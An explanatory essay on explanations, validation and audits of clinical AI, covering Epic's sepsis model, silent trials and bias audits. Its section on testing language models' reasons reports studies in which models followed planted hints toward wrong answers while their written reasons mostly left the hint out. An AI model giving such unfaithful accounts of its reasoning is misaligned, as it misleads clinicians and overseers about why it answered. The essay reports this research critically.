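Even an imperfect explanation might help a clinician notice that a system has gone wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions the researchers had systematically biased. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. Participants' accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

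| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard, with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased, with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that explanations left most of the loss in place. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations visibly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. One likely reason this visible sign of a fault didn't help is that a coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the model's output came from but not what the model detected there, and a doctor can usually think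 of a medical reason to look at that spot.

That experiment used image models from before the spread of language models, and results from later imaging studies are more mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. But when 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant further gain. The systematic review that reports this result, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

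Some evidence suggests that explanations help people reject bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians who were given explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training sometimes corrected their misreading of a radiology report after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. Presumably the explanation drew their attention to something useful, even though the prediction based on it was wrong.

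Explanations also affect trust, which is easier to measure but also easier to misinterpret. Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* said that explanations increased their trust in a model's predictions, and that feature contributions like the bars above increased it most. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and the lactate example shows that a contribution chart looks just as convincing when the prediction is wrong.

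### Testing a language model's reasons

A language model's reasons are easier to read than a saliency map, which makes it more important to know whether they are faithful. One way to test this is to remove the text the model cited and ask the question again. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used this test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that each reason relied on. When the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases.

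Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models, most of them small or older, with 150 questions. Only 23.3% of the concepts that the models cited were necessary for the answer. In their worked example, a model diagnosed a newborn with a genetic syndrome and cited five concepts. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial abnormalities did not. The researchers also counted the syndrome itself as a necessary concept, but the printed case never mentions it, so it is unclear what they deleted.

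These figures overstate the problem. Exam questions often contain several clues that point to the same answer. A doctor who diagnoses malaria from a fever, a blood test and a recent trip could make the same diagnosis without knowing about the trip, even though it had influenced the decision. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence. Overlapping clues may also explain why correct answers scored lower for faithfulness than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398) in the study by Bolla and colleagues. Models are more often right on easy questions, which probably contain the most redundant clues. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that the models took shortcuts and rationalised them afterwards.

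Planted hints give stronger evidence. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the three models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. An earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis in a patient's record is a similar hint. If a model followed it without saying so, the next doctor would read a fluent argument from the patient's symptoms and not learn that the answer came from the old note.

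Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. In non-medical tests, they generated many explanations for each question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned a hint attributed to a professor rose to nearly 90%. Generating more explanations made little difference for hints in the question's formatting or metadata. Their distinction between incomplete and false explanations is fair, but it matters less to a doctor, who usually reads only one explanation and would be misled by either kind.

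Faithfulness also varies with the model and the question. On one medical question in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a Claude model's explanations omitted the most influential concept 84% of the time, while on another question two GPT models always mentioned the most influential concept. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer models, trained to reason at length, on general questions. These models acknowledged a hint in 69.7% of cases where it had influenced the answer, and the rate ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% by type of hint. How to measure faithfulness is also unsettled. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with people, the rate was 53.9% when a language model judged the explanations and 97.3% under an automated pipeline.

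The medical tests have mostly used exam questions, which are much tidier than patients' records. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) say faithfulness has the weakest coverage in the field. They found only one clinical deletion study, and it also used multiple-choice questions. Even so, 14 of the 35 medical AI papers on chain of thought that Barez and colleagues examined relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked.

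### Can an explanation justify trust in one decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that the explanation methods then available can't show whether an individual output is correct. A method may describe a model's behaviour reasonably well on average and still fail for an individual patient. The doctor has no independent way to tell when it has failed, so the explanation becomes another output that somebody would have to check. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommended rigorous validation as a more direct route to safety and opposed requiring explanations for clinical AI. Later tests of language models have mostly strengthened their case.

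*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* replies that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgement. That's true, but people also rely on an expert's training and record. A patient would be unwise to trust a surgeon who explained her decisions well but had never tracked her complications. The comparison with experts therefore supports using explanations to supplement measured performance, which Ghassemi and colleagues could accept.

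Another defence of explanations is that developers can use them to find faults, which doesn't depend on the doctor at the bedside. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* considers them essential for locating a failure in a particular part of a system. A developer who looks at a thousand saliency maps together might notice that a model keeps responding to bone density, even though a clinician with six cases did not. This defence seems right, but maps that show no faults would not prove that the model is sound, since even defenders of these methods doubt that they reliably reveal when a model depends on misleading patterns.

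Explanations can also support an appeal. An older woman whose funding score is too low needs to know which answers produced it. If the breakdown shows that the assessor recorded her as able to dress without help, she or her daughter can dispute that entry. She doesn't need to understand the whole scoring tool, but the breakdown has to show accurately how the tool produced her score, or she may spend months contesting an answer that made no difference. This is a good reason to use readable models for such decisions, where a points system is often feasible.

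The remaining argument for explanations is that patients are owed them even if they make no decision more accurate. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* connects explanations with informed choice and with the exchange of information between doctor and patient, though it finds current methods somewhat unsatisfactory. If patients are owed an explanation, it must be true and not merely plausible. Patients may also find it hard to tell the difference. When five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three commercial models' answers to patients' questions, the physicians separated better answers from worse ones, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. A doctor can provide much of what a patient needs in order to choose, such as the likely benefit of a treatment and the alternatives, without explaining how the model works.

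### Two alarms at three in the morning

A hospital might have to choose between two programs that warn of deterioration. The first gives no reasons, but the hospital has run it on 5,000 of its own patients and found that a quarter of its alarms were correct and that it caught 80% of the patients who deteriorated. The second displays contribution bars with every alarm, but nobody has measured how often its alarms are correct.

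The hospital should choose the opaque program, because a nurse who gets an alarm from it knows that the chance of real trouble is about one in four. That is high enough to justify going to the bedside but too low to justify starting a risky treatment. An alarm from the explained program shows her that breathing rate and lactate raised the score, but she doesn't know whether one such alarm in four is correct or one in a hundred. She could examine the patient and judge the two readings herself, but she could have done that without the program.

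Suppose the patient has a chronic lung disease and always breathes fast. The one-in-four figure is an average over all patients and may be too high for him. Bars showing that the score was high mainly because of his breathing rate would give the nurse a reason to discount the alarm, which the average alone cannot do. But the bars would have to reflect how the program computed the score. How far she should discount the alarm also depends on how often the program is right about patients with lung disease, which would have to be measured too.

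The hospital could add bars to the opaque program. To find out whether they help, it would have to show the same alarms to two groups of nurses, one with the bars and one without, and count how many correct alarms each group acted on and how many false ones it dismissed. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found that researchers in their field rarely evaluate even whether clinicians understand the explanations.

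## Validation before use

Validation means measuring a system's performance on patients or data that its developers did not use to build it. The hospital with two alarms could choose sensibly because it had tested one of them on 5,000 of its own patients. One product can have several legitimate but very different accuracy figures, because the result depends on the patients and on how the disease is defined.

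### What the measures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it doesn't flag. A nurse answering an alarm can't use either figure directly, because both assume it is already known whether the patient has the condition, which is what she is trying to find out. She needs the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct.

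Calibration is how closely predicted risks match outcomes. If a well-calibrated program gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them turn out to have the condition. If the program doubled every predicted risk, it would rank patients just as well, but a doctor who acted on its percentages would treat too many people. Some scores look like percentages but aren't. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 from Epic's current sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk.

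The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients. Suppose two hospitals install the same alarm, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and each uses it on 1,000 patients:

| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
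| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

The positive predictive value is sensitivity × base rate, divided by the sum of that product and (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Both hospitals have about the same number of false alarms, because most patients in each do not have the condition, but the second hospital has far fewer real cases. Its nurses make about seven visits for each real case, while nurses at the first hospital make about two, so the same software can be useful in one hospital and a burden in another.

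In the study of four health systems by Wong and colleagues, Epic's sepsis model ranked patients better at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUROC 0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). But at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 20% of the alarms at MetroHealth were correct, compared with 26% at Oregon. The evaluators counted sepsis in 1.8% of MetroHealth's patients and 6.4% of Oregon's.

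The worked example keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they also vary with the patients. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits in their data were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Most of those patients were presumably easy to tell apart from people with sepsis, which would inflate the overall AUROC.

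### Four kinds of validation

In internal validation, developers hold back some of their own records and test the model on them. A good result shows that the model has learned patterns that hold beyond the patients whose records it was trained on, but not that it works elsewhere. Internal validation also can't reveal a badly chosen definition of the disease, because the held-back records use the same definition.

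External validation tests a model on patients from other hospitals, ideally with independent researchers running the test. It shows whether the model's performance holds at those hospitals, but performance may still differ at hospitals that weren't included.

Local validation measures the system's sensitivity and positive predictive value at the hospital that intends to use it, at the threshold the hospital plans to set. The test usually runs on past records, which may be tidier than live data. For example, a laboratory result in last year's record may have reached the system hours after the model would have needed it.

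A silent trial runs the system on live cases while hiding its outputs from those giving care. It tests the model, the data feed and the timing together, and keeps the alerts from influencing the outcome. Researchers commonly identify sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that doctors can see may prompt the orders that later count as evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their study, which began after the new model went live. They could not run the model silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts, but they were reassured that recorded sepsis rates did not change.

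A silent trial can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would do better. That requires a trial in which some clinicians see the alerts and others don't.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic developed and validated the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* cites an Epic report in which 16% of alarms were correct at a low threshold and 50% at a high one. By 2021, 170 Epic customers were using the model.

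Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent validation of the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its specificity was 83%, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

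The model had a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of the patients it did not flag were free of sepsis. This was only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who were free of it. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan team, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Epic's internal validation could not have revealed the problem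 with its definition, because it tested the model against that same definition.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning required before use, and that their low threshold suited a team that wanted to flag more patients. It also said that customers' administrators could see the full formula. The objection about the threshold is weak, because the model missed 67% of cases even at the low threshold and would have missed more at a higher one, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is fairer, because Michigan had not tested a tuned version of the model.

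Further studies found that the model's performance varied among nine hospitals (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*) and that the model relied heavily on doctors' own suspicions, as described earlier. By then, Epic had replaced the model. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. The second version, released in 2022, uses many decision trees instead of a single formula. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis.

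Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version at three sites. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for these figures. Outside evaluations have since included a 2025 study of 35,076 emergency visits, which found an AUROC of 0.90, and three larger or broader studies in 2026. One of these was a silent trial by Dutta and colleagues. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested an untuned copy that was running silently at three hospitals near Boston.

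| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, tuned locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Second, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The evaluators chose different thresholds, so the last two columns can't be used to rank the hospitals. The second version beat the first on every measure at all four sites where Wong and colleagues compared them. Epic said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* that customers were seeing fewer false positives, which is therefore plausible, but the second version is still wrong about most of the patients it flags.

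The results are worse than the table suggests when excluded cases are counted. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and the evaluators excluded them. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Measured accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and the same scores. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 but 2,366 under the definition used in Medicare's quality reporting, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three definitions.

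Tuttle and colleagues found a larger gap when they evaluated scores hourly instead of once per patient. The usual method uses each patient's highest score before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. But staff receive alerts hour by hour. When the researchers judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce interruptions for staff, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

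Their preprint covers one hospital group and an untuned model, and local training might well have improved the result. But Wong and colleagues found a similar alert burden with tuned models, which produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

### A silent trial step by step

Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe how a model can earn its place on a doctor's screen. PACS-AI is free software, installed at six Canadian hospitals, that runs AI models on medical images inside the hospital. The procedure goes roughly like this:

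1. The developer writes a "model facts" label. It states the intended use, the eligible patients, the model's accuracy overall and by subgroup, its calibration, its known failures and the date of its last validation. The platform will not display a model's results to clinicians without a label.
2. The hospital runs the model on ten benchmark examinations and checks that it reproduces the developer's results. The team added this step after finding that different versions of a common programming library processed images differently and changed the predictions.
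3. Hospitals run the same packaged model on their archives, so that differences between scanners and patients show up before any clinician sees a result.
4. The model runs silently on live cases. The platform checks the image archive about once a minute, selects eligible examinations and runs the model. It logs the input, the output, the time and the model version, and records a reason whenever a model did not run.
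5. The team compares the hidden outputs with a reference test and decides whether to release the model.

CathEF, one of the first models to complete the process, uses X-ray films of the coronary arteries to estimate how strongly the heart pumps. In 207 patients at two hospitals, researchers compared its estimates with ultrasound scans done within seven days. Its AUROC for detecting a seriously weakened heart was 0.90. It did less well when the ultrasound came more than two days later, possibly because the heart's function had changed in between, so evaluators in a silent trial have to choose the reference test as carefully as the model.

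The checks before release also caught faults unrelated to accuracy. Some models lacked files they needed to run, and one label named the wrong type of image. The team kept those models off clinicians' screens. In live use, 92 of 607 runs in the summer of 2026 stopped because the examination contained no suitable images. Testing on a hand-picked set of films would not have revealed that problem.

Kadoury and colleagues describe their own platform, and four of the six hospitals use it mainly on past images. They report that the models run and how well the models discriminate, but not whether patients benefit.

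### Why language models are harder to validate

Evaluators can check a sepsis model's numerical output against the patient's record, which later shows whether sepsis followed. A language model is harder to validate because it writes free text on almost any subject, and there is often no single right answer to compare it with. Even an answer that is accurate in every sentence can omit an essential warning.

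A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Clinicians can ask for the same advice in many ways, and a test covers only a few of them. In the experiment with planted hints described earlier, one added line made leading models choose a wrong answer most of the time. A language model may also answer differently when it gets the same case twice. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this variation in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, running a small model five times on each case. In the half of cases with the most consistent diagnoses, 98.9% were correct, compared with 89.8% in the half where the model assigned its own words the highest probability.

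Somebody also has to grade the answers. Doctors are slow and expensive graders, and two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more, according to Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. Developers therefore use a second language model to grade the answers. Such graders tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, the small model graded its own diagnoses. A larger model agreed with more than 99% of the grades for cases of seven common emergencies, but with only 86% to 90% for cases from across medicine. The small model's diagnostic accuracy also fell, from 84% on the emergencies to 48% on the broader set, so automated grading was less dependable where the diagnoses were worse.

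Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, almost all of them Google employees, propose combining three methods. Multiple-choice exams test basic knowledge and take few resources to run, although a model may have seen the questions in training. Developers next check AI graders against doctors' ratings, then use them to score large numbers of free-text answers. Finally, experts review difficult cases and try to provoke unsafe answers. All three methods assess accuracy, safety and usefulness, and the developers choose the tasks by working through what a particular user would try to do, such as drafting a discharge summary.

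Combining the methods is sensible because they have different weaknesses. But the paper only presents a framework and doesn't test whether models that pass are safer in use than models that fail. It lets the teams building each product set the passing marks, and leaves the question of whether a particular person can act on an answer to future work. It also calls for independent validation without saying who should do it or pay for it, so for now developers can follow the whole scheme while still evaluating their own product.

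Qiu and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether a model may diagnose some cases without review. The hospital tries the model on local cases with known diagnoses and selects the half in which the evidence looks most sufficient. The model may handle such cases without review only if the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 95% of its diagnoses are correct. If the model fails, the hospital can try again with five runs per case, and if that fails too, clinicians review everything. The model passed on the common emergencies, needed five runs per case to pass on abdominal pain, and failed on the cases from across medicine and on liver cancer records without imaging results. A pass-or-fail test is more useful to a hospital than an average score, but this one still allows up to one in twenty unreviewed diagnoses to be wrong.

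### Must every site validate?

Wong and colleagues want every health system that installs Epic's model to validate it locally, and their own data support this. If Michigan had used the threshold of 37 that suited Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, instead of 14, it would have caught fewer sepsis cases, and nobody would have noticed from the alerts alone. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists for this work. Its concern that more complex models might make local validation impossible has proved exaggerated. Hospitals have tested the more complex second version of Epic's model without needing to understand it, because they only had to compare its scores with patients' outcomes.

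The harder problem is that small providers lack both money and cases. The high vetting costs mentioned earlier were estimates from large hospital systems, and Conteh and colleagues list unequal capacity for governance as one of four main gaps in American oversight. But more money would not give a small hospital more cases to test a model on. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 cases of sepsis between them in five and a half months, and only 19 under the Medicare definition. If the model caught 40 of 50 cases at one of them, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If it caught eight of ten, the range would be about 49% to 94%.

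The admission test for language models has the same limit. Under its formula, even a model that made no mistakes would need 52 accepted cases to pass, or about 104 cases in total, because the model accepts only half. The limit is more severe for a care home. If its residents have 30 falls in a year and a sensor detects all of them, the sensor's true miss rate could still be nearly one in ten. The home would also need another way to find out about any falls the sensor missed.

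Requiring every site to validate a program is too strict if each provider must produce its own precise accuracy figures, but some checks need few cases or none. A small hospital can run benchmark examinations, confirm that live data arrive on time and count the program's alarms during a month when they are hidden from staff. The count alone can rule out a bad product. If a program flags 200 patients in a month when the hospital treats ten cases of sepsis, at most 5% of the flagged patients can have it, whatever accuracy the vendor reports.

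Small hospitals could get the accuracy figures by pooling their results. Twenty hospitals the size of those two would have about 1,000 cases of sepsis in the same period. Kadoury and colleagues note that hospitals can run the same packaged model on their own archives without sending patient data anywhere. The hospitals would have to be similar enough for a pooled figure to apply to each of them, since an average of the Michigan and MetroHealth results would be wrong for both. Somebody would also have to organise the work, and the vendor is the only party that already deals with all the hospitals.

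## Audits from outside

In an audit, people who did not build a system and do not depend on it examine its behaviour. Anyone can validate a system, including the company that sells it, but a vendor that pooled its customers' results would still be judging its own product. Auditors may also look for faults that an overall accuracy figure does not show, such as a program describing women's needs less fully than men's.

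Outside auditors vary in how independent they are. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model had not built it, but they worked for a health system that was using it. A consultant hired by the manufacturer has more reason to be lenient than they did, and a university team with its own funding and data has less.

### What auditors can find at each level of access

| What the auditor gets | Faults the auditor can find | Faults the auditor will probably miss |
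|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Wrong answers to test cases; answers that change with a patient's sex or name | Rare failures that nobody thought to test; harm to patients |
| Logs of live use | Missing inputs, interruptions, alerts that staff ignore | Wrong outputs that look normal |
| Patient data and outcomes | Missed cases, false alarms, worse performance for one group | The cause of a fault; errors that the recorded outcome shares |
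| The model itself | Reliance on misleading features; failures that ordinary test cases don't trigger | Harm to patients, unless the auditor also has outcomes |

Auditors with black-box access can only choose inputs and read the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, whatever its inner workings. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if auditors test the version that clinicians use, with realistic inputs.

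Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries, though useful, miss too much. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access, meaning access to the model itself, lets auditors search systematically for inputs that make it fail and examine how it represents information. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Even if sample conversations show no sign of this, the model might still do it in other conversations. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal calculations would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for this are still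 imperfect.

They also recommend giving auditors documents about how developers built and tested the system, including its training data. A manufacturer can provide these without handing over the model, and they may be more useful to a hospital, because an auditor couldn't learn from a sepsis model's numerical weights alone how many patients it had missed.

### Changing one detail in a record

Auditors can test for unequal treatment with queries alone by using matched pairs:

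1. Choose an attribute that should not affect the output, such as the sex of a person who needs help with washing.
2. Copy each record and change only that attribute. Leave out records in which the attribute matters, such as those that mention a mastectomy.
3. Run the system on both versions with the same settings. If its outputs vary from run to run, run each version several times.
4. Compare the two outputs using a measure chosen in advance.
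5. Repeat this for many records and test whether the differences favour one group more often than chance would explain.

Suppose a tool scores 100 pairs of records and gives different scores in 20 of them. If sex made no difference, the woman's score should be lower about as often as the man's. If hers is lower in 15 of the 20, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so the auditor has some evidence of bias. If hers is lower in 12, chance would do so about 50% of the time, and the result shows very little.

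The underlying standard is counterfactual fairness. For a person with attribute *a* and other characteristics *x*, it requires every possible output *y* to be equally likely if the attribute were *a′* instead:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Here Ŷ(a) is the system's output when the attribute has the value *a*. The formula is easy to apply to a score but harder to apply to text, because two summaries can differ in many harmless ways.

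### Summaries of older people's care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used matched pairs to test language models that summarise social workers' notes. Over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). An older person's file can span decades, so a summary may determine what a busy worker notices.

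Rickman selected descriptions of 200 to 500 words about the needs of older adults from the records of 3,046 people in one London authority. Rickman removed near-duplicates and cases in which sex mattered, then used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to rewrite each remaining description with the person's sex changed. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617. Four models then summarised both versions of each description at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

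Words about health and appearance were equally common in the male and female originals, so any difference in the summaries came from the models:

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

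Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any measure, and the two older models showed some. Gemma also used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications after a fall. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in the summaries from all four models, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's illnesses rather than inventing men's.

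Differences of 5% and 8% are modest, and the most striking pairs are not typical. But social workers read individual summaries, and a diagnosis missing from one could affect how urgent that person's case seems. The study didn't measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care. It also tested models rather than the products that councils buy, which may use other models or instructions.

Rickman also had to check the measuring tools. One program for scoring the tone of a text gave different scores to records that were identical except for sex, so Rickman dropped it. The two remaining programs barely agreed with each other (their correlation was 0.09), which makes the word counts more convincing than the tone scores. Another weakness is that Llama 3 prepared the swapped records and was also one of the models under test. The checks on sentence length make a large distortion unlikely, but an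 auditor would do better to prepare the records with a separate tool.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender (93.7%) found bias. Researchers may be more likely to publish when they find bias, so this doesn't mean that nearly every model is biased. Rickman cites other work on summaries of Wikipedia content that found more gender bias in Llama 3. A council therefore needs the product it uses tested on records like its own. Rickman's code is public, so this need not be expensive.

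Matched pairs have a more basic limit. In an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus warn that auditors can rarely isolate an aspect of discrimination as easily as they can change a name. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" in a record doesn't alter what the social worker chose to write down. If social workers record women's pain less often than men's, both versions of a woman's record will understate her pain.

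### Predicting cost in place of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found the fault in the care-management algorithm described earlier by comparing its scores with patients' later health. A matched-pair test for race would have missed the fault because race was not one of the algorithm's inputs. American health systems used the algorithm to choose people for programmes that offered extra nursing support and appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

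The researchers compared patients with the same score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain this because they knew that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. It did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so even accurate cost predictions understated their need for care.

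Ordinary checks would have missed this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional test of validity, since cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it well. A test for equal scores would have missed the problem too. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes demographic parity, which requires a system to give each group positive predictions at the same rate, and warns that such measures need to be used carefully in medicine. In this case, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active illnesses and White patients 1.2, yet their average scores were nearly equal, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles.

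The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at that point. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could match that, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% with a model that predicted cost and nearly double that, 26.7%, with one that predicted chronic illness.

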